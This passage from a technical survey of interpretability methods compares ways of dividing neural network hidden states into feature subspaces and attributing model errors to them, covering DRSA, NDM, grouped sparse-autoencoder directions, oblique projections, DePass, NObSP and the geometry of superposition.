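Any division into orthogonal subspaces that fill the space, including a random one, gives a correct total. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the subspaces match the network's features.

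In VGG16, an undivided hidden state again scored 5.97. DRSA reduced this to 2.81, compared with 3.20 for a version that didn't use the network's response and 4.07 for random subspaces. Random subspaces achieved 60% of DRSA's improvement. In the newer classifier NFNet-F0, DRSA and the version that didn't use the network's response both scored 1.96. Chormai and colleagues also compared DRSA with a method that learns concept directions from labels. Those directions weren't orthogonal, so the researchers had to adapt their formula to include them.

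In one example of a model error, VGG16 associates the class "carton" with watermarks in Chinese characters. The researchers inspected heatmaps and found that one of the four DRSA subspaces responded strongly to the watermarks. This subspace's relevance distinguished images where VGG16 relied on the watermark from those where it didn't with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for a method that groups similar heatmaps. When the researchers added watermarks to a quarter of the images of objects that VGG16 tends to confuse with cartons, such as crates and envelopes, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%.

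To repair these errors, they subtracted the subspace's relevance from the carton score. They subtracted only the amount above its average for carton images, because the subspace also contained evidence unrelated to watermarks. This regained 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images regained 4.8 points, but required creating those images artificially.

PRCA and DRSA explain an output, whether it is right or wrong. Chormai and colleagues applied them to class scores. Setting *c* to the gradient of the loss would adapt the same formula to search for subspaces that account for the loss.

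### Groups of sparse-autoencoder directions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, but they find single directions, and some features, such as the days of the week, take more than one direction to represent. In 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues introduced a way to find such features by grouping similar SAE directions. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) adapted this method to divide the whole representation space into subspaces.

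Their version first groups the SAE directions by their cosines. For each group, it reconstructs the hidden states using only that group's directions and applies a singular value decomposition to the results. The strongest directions from the decomposition become the group's subspace. Before moving to the next group, the algorithm removes everything that lies in the subspaces already chosen. The final subspaces are therefore orthogonal, even if the original groups overlapped.

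Any overlap between groups goes to whichever comes first, so their order affects the result. When Huang and Hahn linked each direction to its nearest neighbours, they usually got a few very large groups and many tiny ones, and none of the divisions met their limits on the number and size of subspaces. Grouping the directions with spectral clustering instead gave usable results.

### Neighbour distance minimisation

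Huang and Hahn also developed *neighbour distance minimisation* (NDM), which uses neither labels nor an SAE. The method relies on many features being mutually exclusive. If the previous token is "the", for example, it can't also be "a". Such features can share a small subspace without interfering, because they are never active together. Features that do occur together interfere less if they lie in orthogonal subspaces.

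They first checked this idea in toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues. The networks had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. Training placed the groups in orthogonal subspaces, although nothing in the set-up required this. The separation weakened when each group was inactive 75% of the time, because features from different groups were then rarely active together. It also broke down in a network with four groups and only 10 dimensions, where two of the groups had to overlap.

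NDM looks for such groups in networks whose features are unknown. It takes a large sample of hidden states from one layer and learns an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the space and may also reflect it. It then divides the transformed coordinates into blocks, each of which is a subspace. Within each block, it finds each hidden state's nearest neighbour and adjusts the matrix to reduce the distances between these neighbours.

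A three-dimensional example shows why this can work. Suppose three mutually exclusive features lie in a horizontal plane and a separate group lies on the vertical axis. Projected onto the horizontal plane, every hidden state falls on one of three lines, so its nearest neighbour is usually close. If the plane instead mixes the two groups, the projected states spread over its whole area, so neighbours are further apart.

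The method must also determine how many subspaces to use. NDM initially divides GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional hidden states into 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. It merges two blocks when their *mutual information*, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, remains high for their size. With the best settings, merging left 11 to 13 subspaces per layer. Each layer took about two hours on one H100 GPU.

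Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on tasks for which earlier work had located certain information inside GPT-2 small. One task is to complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any later year is valid. They changed 1732 to 1701 and copied one subspace at a time from the run on the changed prompt into the run on the original. If one subspace holds the starting year, copying it should have a much larger effect than copying any other. Copying one 64-dimensional subspace reduced the total probability of valid years by 29.7 percentage points, while no other subspace reduced it by more than 5.4 points.

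They summarise this concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and approaches 1 if a single subspace has the entire effect. They consider a value above 0.6 satisfactory. The averages below cover five tests, four of them based on sentences like the John-and-Mary example, with and without adjustments for the size and variance of each subspace.

| Source of the subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
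|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Grouped SAE directions | 0.56 |
| Principal components, in two different orders | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

Before the adjustments, NDM scored lower than grouped SAE directions on the test that changed the name of the sentence's subject (0.50 versus 0.74). Its average of 0.71 is the best result from 24 combinations of settings, which Huang and Hahn compared using the same five tests, and the lowest was 0.52. The results also depended on the text used to collect hidden states. With OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, the best average they report was 0.61. The SAE method was similarly sensitive to its settings. It scored 0.56 when 100 groups were taken in order of size and 0.45 when the groups with the most similar directions came first.

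Huang and Hahn then tried to interpret each subspace by finding inputs that produced similar vectors in it. In GPT-2 small's fifth layer, separate subspaces represented the previous token, the position in the text, the topic and whether a word had been repeated. Five others represented slightly different aspects of the most recent words. The researchers found no clear interpretation for the remaining two.

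A test on Qwen2.5-1.5B is more relevant to model errors. One prompt falsely stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model had to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". Across more than 500 such prompts, the model repeated the false answer about 60% of the time.

Replacing both occurrences of the name with an invented one prevents the model from using what it knows about Planck. When Huang and Hahn copied one 256-dimensional subspace from this run into the original run, the model gave the false answer every time. Replacing only the first occurrence breaks the connection with the false statement. Copying the same 256-dimensional subspace from this second run left the rate of correct answers unchanged, while a separate 64-dimensional subspace affected only the model's use of the false statement. NDM had therefore separated the influence of the model's knowledge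 about Planck from that of the false statement. Huang and Hahn caution that these subspaces may hold information that helps the model retrieve an answer, rather than the answer itself.

### Imposed orthogonality

DRSA, NDM, and Huang and Hahn's version of SAE grouping can only produce orthogonal subspaces, so their results aren't evidence that the network's features are orthogonal. Suppose a network represents two features along (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which are 45 degrees apart. A method that must divide the plane into two orthogonal lines can match at most one of these directions.

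How well an imposed division works provides some indirect evidence about whether features overlap. If important features overlapped heavily, copying one subspace would probably affect several of them, and the effects in GPT-2 small would be less concentrated. But all the methods in Huang and Hahn's comparison used orthogonal subspaces, so the scores don't show whether overlapping subspaces would have worked better. Huang and Hahn suggest that assuming orthogonality may have made some of the subspaces hard to interpret.

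Orthogonal axes can describe any single subspace without distorting it, whatever the angles between the features inside it. The axes of an error subspace or a PRCA subspace therefore need not correspond to separate features. CAVs and differences of means do not constrain the angles between concepts, but those angles depend partly on which concepts occur together in the examples.

| Method | Needs labels? | Uses the error? | Forces different subspaces to be orthogonal? |
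|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vectors | Yes, for each concept | No | No, unless researchers add a penalty |
| Difference of means | Yes, or contrasting pairs | Only when comparing right and wrong runs | No |
| Contrastive error subspace | Only right or wrong | Yes | No, it finds one subspace per head |
| PRCA | No concept labels | No, it uses relevance to the output | Only the chosen subspace and the remainder |
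| DRSA | No concept labels | No, it uses relevance to the output | Yes |
| Grouped SAE directions | No | No | Yes in Huang and Hahn's version |
| NDM | No | No | Yes |

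## Dividing the error among subspaces by projection

A researcher can estimate how much each feature subspace contributed to an error. The first-order estimate of the change in loss is g · δ, where δ is the change in the hidden state from a successful run to a failed one, and g is the gradient of the loss at the successful state. Splitting δ into one part per subspace also splits this estimate. A positive share means that the change in that subspace raised the loss.

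### Orthogonal subspaces

As before, let the columns of U be orthogonal unit vectors that span a subspace. The *orthogonal projector* onto that subspace is

P = UUᵀ

Uᵀδ gives δ's coordinates within the subspace, and multiplying by U turns them back into a vector in the full space. When a single unit vector u spans the subspace, Pδ = (u · δ)u. P equals its own transpose. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so PP = P.

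As in DRSA, the projectors onto orthogonal subspaces that together fill the space add up to the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. The shares therefore add up to the whole effect:

g · P₁δ + g · P₂δ + … + g · P_Kδ = g · δ

For example, let δ be (0.6, 0.8) and g be (1, 0.5), and let the subspaces be the horizontal and vertical axes. The horizontal share is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 and the vertical share is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. They add up to 1.0, which is g · δ. If the feature subspaces don't span the whole space, everything orthogonal to them forms one more subspace, and the total must include its share.

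The same algebra works if we replace g with the average gradient from integrated gradients, as Chormai and colleagues show for paths that start from a hidden state of zero. It defines "orthogonal" by the ordinary dot product, though another inner product could be used.

### Double counting

Now replace the vertical axis with a direction that overlaps the horizontal one. Let u₁ be (1, 0) and u₂ be (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. If only the second feature changed, by one unit, then δ equals u₂. The gradient is still (1, 0.5), and the true first-order effect is still 1.0.

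Projecting δ onto u₂ returns all of δ, so u₂'s share is 1.0. Projecting δ onto u₁ gives (0.6, 0), so u₁'s share is 0.6. The total is 1.6, even though u₁ did not change. Dividing both shares by 1.6 would make them add up to 100%, but it would still assign 37.5% of the error to u₁.

The general formula shows where the extra blame comes from. If the features change by x₁ and x₂, and c is the cosine between their directions, then

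u₁ · δ = x₁ + c x₂

The term c x₂ is interference from the second feature. Such interference can reverse the sign of a share. Suppose the first feature rises by 2 and the second falls by 1, so that δ is (1.4, −0.8). The second feature's true contribution is −1, meaning its change lowered the loss, but its separate projection gives +0.2, as if the change had raised the loss.

### Fitting the directions together

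A joint fit avoids this by looking for coefficients that rebuild δ from all the directions at once. If the matrix A has the feature directions as its columns, the best-fitting coefficients are

x = A⁺δ

where A⁺ is the *pseudoinverse* of A. When no direction is a combination of the others, A⁺ equals (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. The product Aᵀδ contains the separate readings, and AᵀA contains the cosines between all pairs of directions. Multiplying by the inverse of AᵀA removes the interference from the readings. For two directions with readings r₁ and r₂, the formula is

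x₁ = (r₁ − c r₂) / (1 − c²)

and x₂ follows by swapping r₁ and r₂. In the example, the readings are 0.6 and 1, so x₁ = (0.6 − 0.6 × 1) / 0.64 = 0 and x₂ = (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) / 0.64 = 1. Each feature's share of the effect is its coefficient times g · u. The shares are therefore 0 and 1.0, which matches what happened.

The part of δ that a joint fit assigns to one subspace is its *oblique projection*. An orthogonal projection moves a vector perpendicular to the target subspace until the vector lies in it, whereas an oblique projection moves the vector parallel to the other subspaces. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) defines the oblique projector by three properties: its output lies in the target subspace, it leaves vectors in the target unchanged, and it sends vectors in the other subspaces to zero. Orthogonal projection onto u₁ lacks the third property, since it sends u₂ to (0.6,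 0).

For subspaces of any size, the oblique projector is

P_k = A_k (A_kᵀ Q A_k)⁺ A_kᵀ Q

The columns of A_k span the target subspace, and Q is the orthogonal projector that removes any component in the span of the other subspaces. The formula first applies Q to δ and to the columns of A_k. It then finds the combination of the projected columns that best matches what remains of δ, and applies the same coefficients to the original columns.

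If every vector can be split in exactly one way into parts from the different subspaces, the oblique projectors add up to the identity matrix, just as orthogonal ones do. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, use such a decomposition for image classifiers. They group hidden states that lie near the same subspace and use PCA to find axes for each group. The subspaces can be at any angle to each other, and the orthogonal complement of their span is added to complete the decomposition. The shares of the class score from the subspaces and the complement then add up exactly to that score, apart from a constant. For one image of a police van, the subspaces seemed to represent features such as livery, blue lights and tyres. All of these subspaces raised the score, and only the complement lowered it.

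### Different splits with the same total

Every row below except the first gives the correct total of 1.0, but the shares differ.

| Method | Share of u₁ | Share of u₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate projections | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Joint fit of δ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Joint fit of g | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonalise, keeping u₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonalise, keeping u₂ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
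| Löwdin orthogonalisation | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

The joint fit splits the gradient g among the directions, then takes the dot product of each part with δ. Splitting the change δ instead gives the same result when the subspaces are orthogonal, but a different one when they overlap, because an oblique projector generally differs from its transpose. Splitting δ shows which features changed, so it is the better choice for comparing two runs.

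The next two rows keep one direction and replace the other with a direction perpendicular to it, so the result depends on the order, as it does in Huang and Hahn's grouping of SAE directions. Löwdin orthogonalisation avoids this by moving both directions as little as possible until they are perpendicular. *Hide and Seek* (2026), a method for measuring how much vision models rely on given concepts, applies Löwdin orthogonalisation to its concept vectors. In the example, Löwdin orthogonalisation still assigns a quarter of the error to a feature that didn't change.

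Vielhaben and colleagues tested the effect of forcing subspaces to be orthogonal, using a ResNet-50 classifier and images from ten classes. For each image, they removed the region associated with the most relevant subspace, filled the gap, and repeated this with the next subspace, and so on. With overlapping subspaces, accuracy kept falling as they removed more regions. With two kinds of orthogonal subspaces, it stopped falling after the first removal, which suggests that those methods had found only one relevant feature. One method used principal components. The other made the overlapping subspaces orthogonal one at a time, starting with the one that accounted for most of the class's output weights. That first subspace would have kept whatever it shared with the rest, so a symmetric method like Löwdin's might have done better.

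The joint fit of δ gives the right answer in the example because u₁ and u₂ are assumed to be the network's own features. If the network's features instead lay along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same δ would mean that the first feature changed by 0.6, and a joint fit to u₁ and u₂ would wrongly give it a coefficient of zero. Adding or removing a direction in a joint fit can also change every other coefficient. A separate projection avoids this problem because it depends on only one subspace. It measures how much of the change lies along that subspace, which is reasonable as long as the results for different subspaces are not added together.

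### Nearly parallel directions

The formula for x₁ divides by 1 − c², which approaches zero as the two directions become parallel, so small errors in δ can produce large errors in the coefficients. Let u₁ be (1, 0) and u₂ be (0.995, 0.1), which are about 6 degrees apart. If δ is (1, 0), the coefficients are 1 and 0. If noise changes δ to (1, 0.05), they become about 0.5 and 0.5. Noise of the same size in the opposite direction makes them about 1.5 and −0.5. A change of only 0.05 in δ can therefore shift half of the attributed error from the first feature to the second, or give the second a large negative share.

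The usual remedy is *ridge regularisation*, which replaces (AᵀA)⁻¹ with (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹, where λ is a small positive number. Caicedo and colleagues use λ = 0.0001. In this example, λ = 0.01 gives coefficients of about 0.66 and 0.33 without the noise, and 0.50 and 0.50 with it. These coefficients are more stable but biased towards equal shares, since the correct ones without noise are 1 and 0. They also don't rebuild δ exactly, so the shares don't add up exactly to g · δ.

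Orthogonalising the directions first doesn't solve the problem. Vision-language models such as SigLIP can produce very similar vectors for two different concepts, and *Hide and Seek* acknowledges that even orthogonal versions of such vectors may not isolate the concepts. If two subspaces share a direction, the data can't determine how to divide a change along it between them. The pseudoinverse still returns a division, but that division results from its rule of keeping the coefficients small. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest removing any shared part from both subspaces and treating it as a separate feature, although they did not need to do this in their experiments.

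### More directions than dimensions

An SAE's dictionary is usually *overcomplete*, meaning it has more directions than the hidden state has dimensions. Some directions are then combinations of others, so a joint fit has infinitely many exact solutions. If we add u₃ = (0, 1) to the example, the change δ = (0.6, 0.8) equals both u₂ and 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₃. With a gradient of (1, 0.5), the first solution attributes the full 1.0 to u₂, while the second attributes 0.6 to u₁ and 0.4 to u₃. Any weighted average of the two solutions also rebuilds δ and gives a total of 1.0.

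Choosing between them requires another criterion. The pseudoinverse minimises the sum of the squared coefficients, which spreads the change over every available direction. The coefficients for the three directions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, and the shares are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead selects u₂ alone, because that sum is 1 for u₂ and 1.4 for the other pair.

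SAE training penalises the total activation for a similar reason. But at run time, the encoder in an SAE of the kind described earlier computes all the activations in a single step rather than searching for the smallest solution, so it in effect determines the split. Two SAEs with the same dictionary and equally good reconstructions could attribute the same mistake to different features because their encoders differ.

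Let Δx_k be the difference in feature k's activation between the two runs, d_k its direction in the dictionary, and Δε the difference in reconstruction error. Then

g · δ = Δx₁(g · d₁) + Δx₂(g · d₂) + … + g · Δε

This is exact for any encoder, as long as the total includes the last term. Projecting δ onto each d_k separately instead discards the encoder's choice and counts the overlapping parts more than once.

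*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. The method replaces the hidden state with its reconstruction and then runs the rest of the network. If the decoder and the rest of the network together form an *affine* function (a linear function plus a constant), the features' contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the resulting output, even if the encoder is non-linear. A class score computed from the last hidden state satisfies this condition, but a softmax probability generally doesn't. Under the same condition, adding a feature to an empty state, removing it from the full state and multiplying its activation by its gradient all give the same contribution.

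The contributions add up to the output the network gives when it uses the reconstruction, which can differ from its original output. For a single class score, the average difference is at most the typical reconstruction error times the length of the class's weight vector. Kůr and colleagues tested this bound on a ResNet-50 with PCA, an SAE and three other methods, using 5 to 50 features each. Just before the final layer, the actual difference was about a quarter of the bound. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the output.

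These dictionaries had far fewer features than the 2,048 dimensions of the ResNet-50's last hidden state, so the test does not cover the overcomplete case. The theorem still applies there because it places no limit on the number of features. But Kůr and colleagues note that the theorem concerns only totals, and that whether the features mean anything must be evaluated separately.

If the coefficients together reconstruct the change in the hidden state, the first-order shares add up to the total whatever the angles between the directions. If the coefficients come from separate projections onto subspaces that together span the space, the shares are guaranteed to add up only when the subspaces are orthogonal.

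### DePass

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, do not use a first-order estimate. Instead, they split a hidden state into parts and carry each part through the remaining layers. To study one feature subspace, they start with Ph and (I − P)h, where h is the hidden state and P the orthogonal projector. The method then runs as follows:

1. Normalisation rescales every part by the same factor, computed from the whole hidden state.
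2. Attention combines information from different tokens using the weights from the original run, applied to each part separately.
3. In the feedforward layers, each neuron keeps its original activation, and a rule divides its output among the parts.
4. At the end, the output matrix turns each part into its own contribution to every logit.

The parts add up to the original hidden state at every layer, and their contributions add up to the original logits. The method doesn't require the starting parts to be orthogonal, so they could also come from oblique projections.

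The rule in step 3 keeps the total exact, but it has no single correct form. Suppose a neuron's input is the sum of 2 from one part and −1 from another. Hong and colleagues apply a softmax to these values, which assigns 95% of the neuron's output to the first part and 5% to the second. Subtracting the minimum from each value and dividing by the sum of the results gives 100% and 0%. Sharing the output in proportion to the inputs gives 200% and −100%. All three rules preserve the total because the shares add up to 100%.

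Hong and colleagues compared these rules by applying them to input tokens. They gave Llama-2-7B factual prompts, masked the 10% of tokens that each rule ranked highest, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The average relative change was 80.8% for the softmax, 64.8% for the version that subtracts the minimum and 59.4% for the proportional version. The tokens ranked highest by the softmax were therefore more influential, but Hong and colleagues describe the rule's origin as heuristic.

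The softmax also makes shares depend on how one groups the parts. In one example, the word "Catalonia" consists of two tokens with scores of 6.16 and 1.27, which sum to 7.43. When Hong and colleagues treated the word as a single part, its score was 6.38. Merging two feature subspaces could change their combined share of the error in the same way.

Their most relevant test concerns errors caused by false statements in the prompt. They trained linear classifiers on hidden states to tell truthful prompts from untruthful ones. An earlier method, TACS, masks tokens whose own hidden states look untruthful. DePass instead traces the untruthful signal back to the input tokens that contributed most to it, and masks the same number of tokens. The table shows accuracy for some of the models on CounterFact, a set of factual completions, and on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA.

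| Model and dataset | No false statement | False statement | With TACS | With DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.5% | 10.2% | 25.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.6% | 3.3% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, CounterFact | 39.4% | 6.5% | 23.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2% | 47.3% | 68.4% | 64.9% |

DePass did better than TACS in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. TACS did better on TruthfulQA for both Qwen2 models. Because the researchers masked the tokens and ran the models again, the gains are evidence that those tokens contributed to the errors. The gains don't show how to divide the error among several feature subspaces, since the classifiers gave only one direction at each layer.

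The test of subspaces is weaker. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, Hong and colleagues split hidden states between a "language" subspace, taken from a classifier of the prompt's language, and its orthogonal complement, which they called "semantic". When they asked about a Dutch mathematician's native language, the semantic part favoured tokens such as "Dutch" and "Holland", while the language part favoured common words such as "nicht" for the German prompt. They also asked Qwen2-7B where Charles Pillsbury had died. The semantic part favoured "Minneapolis" in French, German and Spanish, but its top five tokens for the English prompt were "order", "aug", "which" and "Charles" (twice). They did not test whether removing either part changed the model's answer.

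DePass also keeps the attention weights fixed. If a model answers wrongly because it attended to the wrong word, DePass can trace the information that came from that word, but not what caused the model to attend to it.

### NObSP

Caicedo and colleagues use oblique projections to attribute predictions to input features, such as the columns of a table, rather than to directions in the hidden state. Their method, NObSP, applies these projections to a vector of the network's predictions for a set of examples, so its subspaces lie in a space with one dimension per example.

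For each input feature, the method sets all the other inputs to zero, runs the N examples through the network and records the last hidden states. Each neuron's responses form a list of N numbers, and these lists span the feature's subspace. Running the examples again with only that feature set to zero gives the subspace for everything else. The feature's contribution is the oblique projection of the predictions onto its own subspace, parallel to the other subspace. Any part of the predictions that the contributions don't explain goes into a residual for interactions between features.

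They tested NObSP on networks trained to reproduce a known function:

y = |x₁| + x₂³ + exp(x₃) + sin(2x₄) + 0 · x₅ + noise

The correct contribution of each input is therefore known, and x₅ should have none. The table compares NObSP with integrated gradients and with KernelSHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect over many combinations of the other features. The values are averages over three runs.

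| Method | Match to the true contributions (R²) | Average size of x₅'s contribution | Match of the total to the network's output (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NObSP | 0.989 | 0.009 | 0.975 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.966 | 0.014 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.922 | 0.022 | 1.000 |

The two methods whose contributions added up exactly estimated the individual contributions less accurately. But the test suits NObSP, because the true function is a sum of separate effects with no interactions. Caicedo and colleagues also do not report results for a version of NObSP with orthogonal projections, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from using oblique projections.

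NObSP, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients were also compared on nine real tabular datasets. Each method was scored on how well its ranking of the features matched the change in the prediction when one feature at a time was reset. Integrated gradients scored highest on eight datasets, and all three methods tied on the ninth. NObSP beat KernelSHAP on four.

They also applied a version of NObSP to an image classifier and looked at some of its mistakes. The classifier labelled a picket fence as a space heater with 90% confidence. The four training images with the most similar contributions were all space heaters, whose grids resemble the slats of a fence. When they compared raw hidden states instead, two of the four closest images were picket fences. The contributions reflected how the classifier reached its answer, but they made the wrong answer look well supported.

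## What orthogonality between subspaces requires

Projecting an error onto each feature subspace separately splits it without double counting only when the subspaces are orthogonal. A layer can hold only a limited number of orthogonal subspaces, and two subspaces can be orthogonal by one measure of angle but not by another.

### Principal angles

Two subspaces are orthogonal if every vector in one is at right angles to every vector in the other. If P₁ and P₂ are their orthogonal projectors, this means that

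P₁P₂ = 0

If two subspaces are orthogonal, projecting any vector onto one and then onto the other gives zero. This is stricter than the everyday meaning of "perpendicular". Two walls of a room meet at a right angle, but the planes they lie in are not orthogonal in this sense, because a vector along the vertical line at the corner belongs to both. Two planes need at least four dimensions to be orthogonal.

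*Principal angles* describe the cases in between. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between two vectors, one from each subspace, that are perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. For the two walls, the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees.

To compute the principal angles between two subspaces, let the columns of U₁ be orthogonal unit vectors that span the first subspace, and define U₂ the same way for the second. The singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the angles. For example, suppose that in four dimensions the first two axes span one plane, and (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) span the other. The cosines are 0.6 and 0, so the angles are about 53 and 90 degrees. The *overlap* between two subspaces is the average of the squared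 cosines, which is 0.18 here. It is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when one contains the other.

### How many subspaces can be orthogonal

The dimensions of mutually orthogonal subspaces can't add up to more than d, the number of dimensions of the hidden state. Combining an orthonormal basis from each subspace gives one set of mutually orthogonal unit vectors. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) gives the standard proof that such a set has at most d members. If a linear combination of the vectors equals zero, taking its dot product with any one of them shows that this vector's coefficient is zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space can contain at most d linearly independent vectors.

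GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions can hold twelve mutually orthogonal 64-dimensional subspaces, but a thirteenth could not be orthogonal to all of them. Two 400-dimensional subspaces would share at least 32 dimensions.

When a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, the *Welch bound* gives a minimum for its largest overlap. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n greater than d,

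largest |cosine| ≥ √[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))]

The proof uses the *Gram matrix*, which lists the dot product of every pair of vectors. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of the eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/d, which is reached when d of them equal n/d. The squares of the matrix's entries have the same sum as the squares of its eigenvalues. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) other entries gives an average squared cosine of at least (n − d) / (d(n − 1)). The largest squared cosine must be at least as large as this average.

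Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) that vectors reach this bound only when they form an *equiangular tight frame*, a set in which every pair has the same absolute cosine and the vectors cover all directions of the space evenly. Three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, form such a frame, with absolute cosines of 0.5. For the five evenly spaced vectors in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, the bound is 0.61. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.31 and the other pairs have −0.81, so the average squared cosine is as low as possible but the largest overlap is well above the bound.

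### Why many directions can be nearly orthogonal

Random directions provide a baseline for judging overlaps. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so if the vector is random, each averages 1/d by symmetry. Each coordinate is the cosine between the vector and an axis, and any other fixed direction gives the same average, so the root-mean-square cosine between random directions is 1/√d. Two random k-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of k/d, so two 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small would overlap by about 0.08 by chance.

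An SAE on a small language model might have 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions. At that size, the Welch bound is about 0.019 and random directions have a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.021, so a typical random pair is almost as close to orthogonal as any arrangement of so many directions allows. But the largest cosine among the 134 million random pairs would be about 0.12.

Random directions overlap so little because their dot product is a sum of small positive and negative terms, one for each coordinate, which mostly cancel. The probability that the cosine of the angle between two random directions falls outside the range from −ε to ε is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2), where d is the number of dimensions. A set of n directions has about n²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair has a cosine outside this range is below n² exp(−dε²/2). If n is no more than exp(dε²/4), this bound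 is at most 1. The probability is then less than 1, so some set of n directions has every pair's cosine within the range.

That number grows exponentially with d, but it also depends heavily on the tolerance ε. In 2,304 dimensions, the formula guarantees about 10 billion directions for ε = 0.2. For ε = 0.1, it guarantees only 317, fewer than the 2,304 that can be exactly orthogonal. Doubling the number of dimensions raises these figures to about 10²⁰ and 100,000. As Svozil points out, this shows that the space has room for such directions, but not that a trained network uses that room.

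### How small overlaps add up

Suppose 100 features are active in the 2,304-dimensional hidden state, each with a strength of 1 or −1 at random, and we measure an inactive feature by projecting the hidden state onto its direction. Each active feature typically shifts the reading by about 0.021. Because the signs are random, the squares of these shifts add up, so the typical total interference is √(100/2,304), or about 0.21. If all the shifts had the same sign, they would total about 2.1, more than twice the reading for a feature at full strength.

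Even typical interference causes many false readings. If it is roughly normally distributed, about 270 of the dictionary's inactive features would have readings above 0.5 or below −0.5. Interference would also affect error signals. If 100 features each changed by one unit between a successful run and a failed one, separate projections would typically show a change of about 0.2 units in a feature that stayed the same.

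Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates how many dimensions keep every reading accurate. Let k be the number of active features, ε the permitted error and p the permitted probability of failure. For random directions and no other noise, it is enough that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/p)

If we allow an error of up to 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 2,304 dimensions are enough for 19 active features out of 16,384, while 100 active features would need about 12,000. The formula is conservative and applies to one set of active features. To guarantee accurate readings for every possible set at once, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of the number of active features instead of linearly.

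Fitting all the directions together can still leave large errors. Shi and colleagues derive the smallest possible errors for features whose strengths are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For the dictionary in this example, separate projections give an average squared error of at least 6.1 times a feature's variance, which is worse than always guessing zero. The best linear method gives an error of at least 86% of the variance. Both limits hold no matter how rarely the features are active, but methods that search for a small set of active features can do much better if the directions are suitable.

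### Four inner products

The angles so far come from the ordinary dot product, also known as the *Euclidean inner product*. An *inner product* is a rule that defines lengths and angles by assigning a number to every pair of vectors. Every inner product on the hidden state can be written as

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀBv

where B is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The dot product uses the identity matrix for B.

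Any set of linearly independent directions is orthogonal under some inner product. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the previous section have a Euclidean cosine of 0.6, but they are orthogonal if B has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Orthogonal projection under this inner product gives the same result as the joint fit. An inner product chosen to make the features orthogonal is therefore no evidence that they are separate in the network. Because a change of coordinates turns any inner product into the dot product, no choice of B can make more than d directions orthogonal, and the Welch bound holds for every B.

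The table compares four inner products using the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose the hidden states have mean zero, with a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the rows of the output matrix have a variance of 1 horizontally and 4 vertically.

| Inner product | Formula | Cosine in the example | What a value of zero means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | uᵀv | 0 | The directions are at right angles in the network's own coordinates |
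| Covariance-weighted | uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states | −0.8 | The directions are at right angles after the hidden states have been rescaled to vary equally in all directions |
| L2, for features as functions | Average of f₁(x)f₂(x) over the training data | 0.8 | The features' values have an average product of zero |
| Causal | uᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the covariance of the output rows | 0.6 | Under certain assumptions, the two concepts can vary freely in the output |

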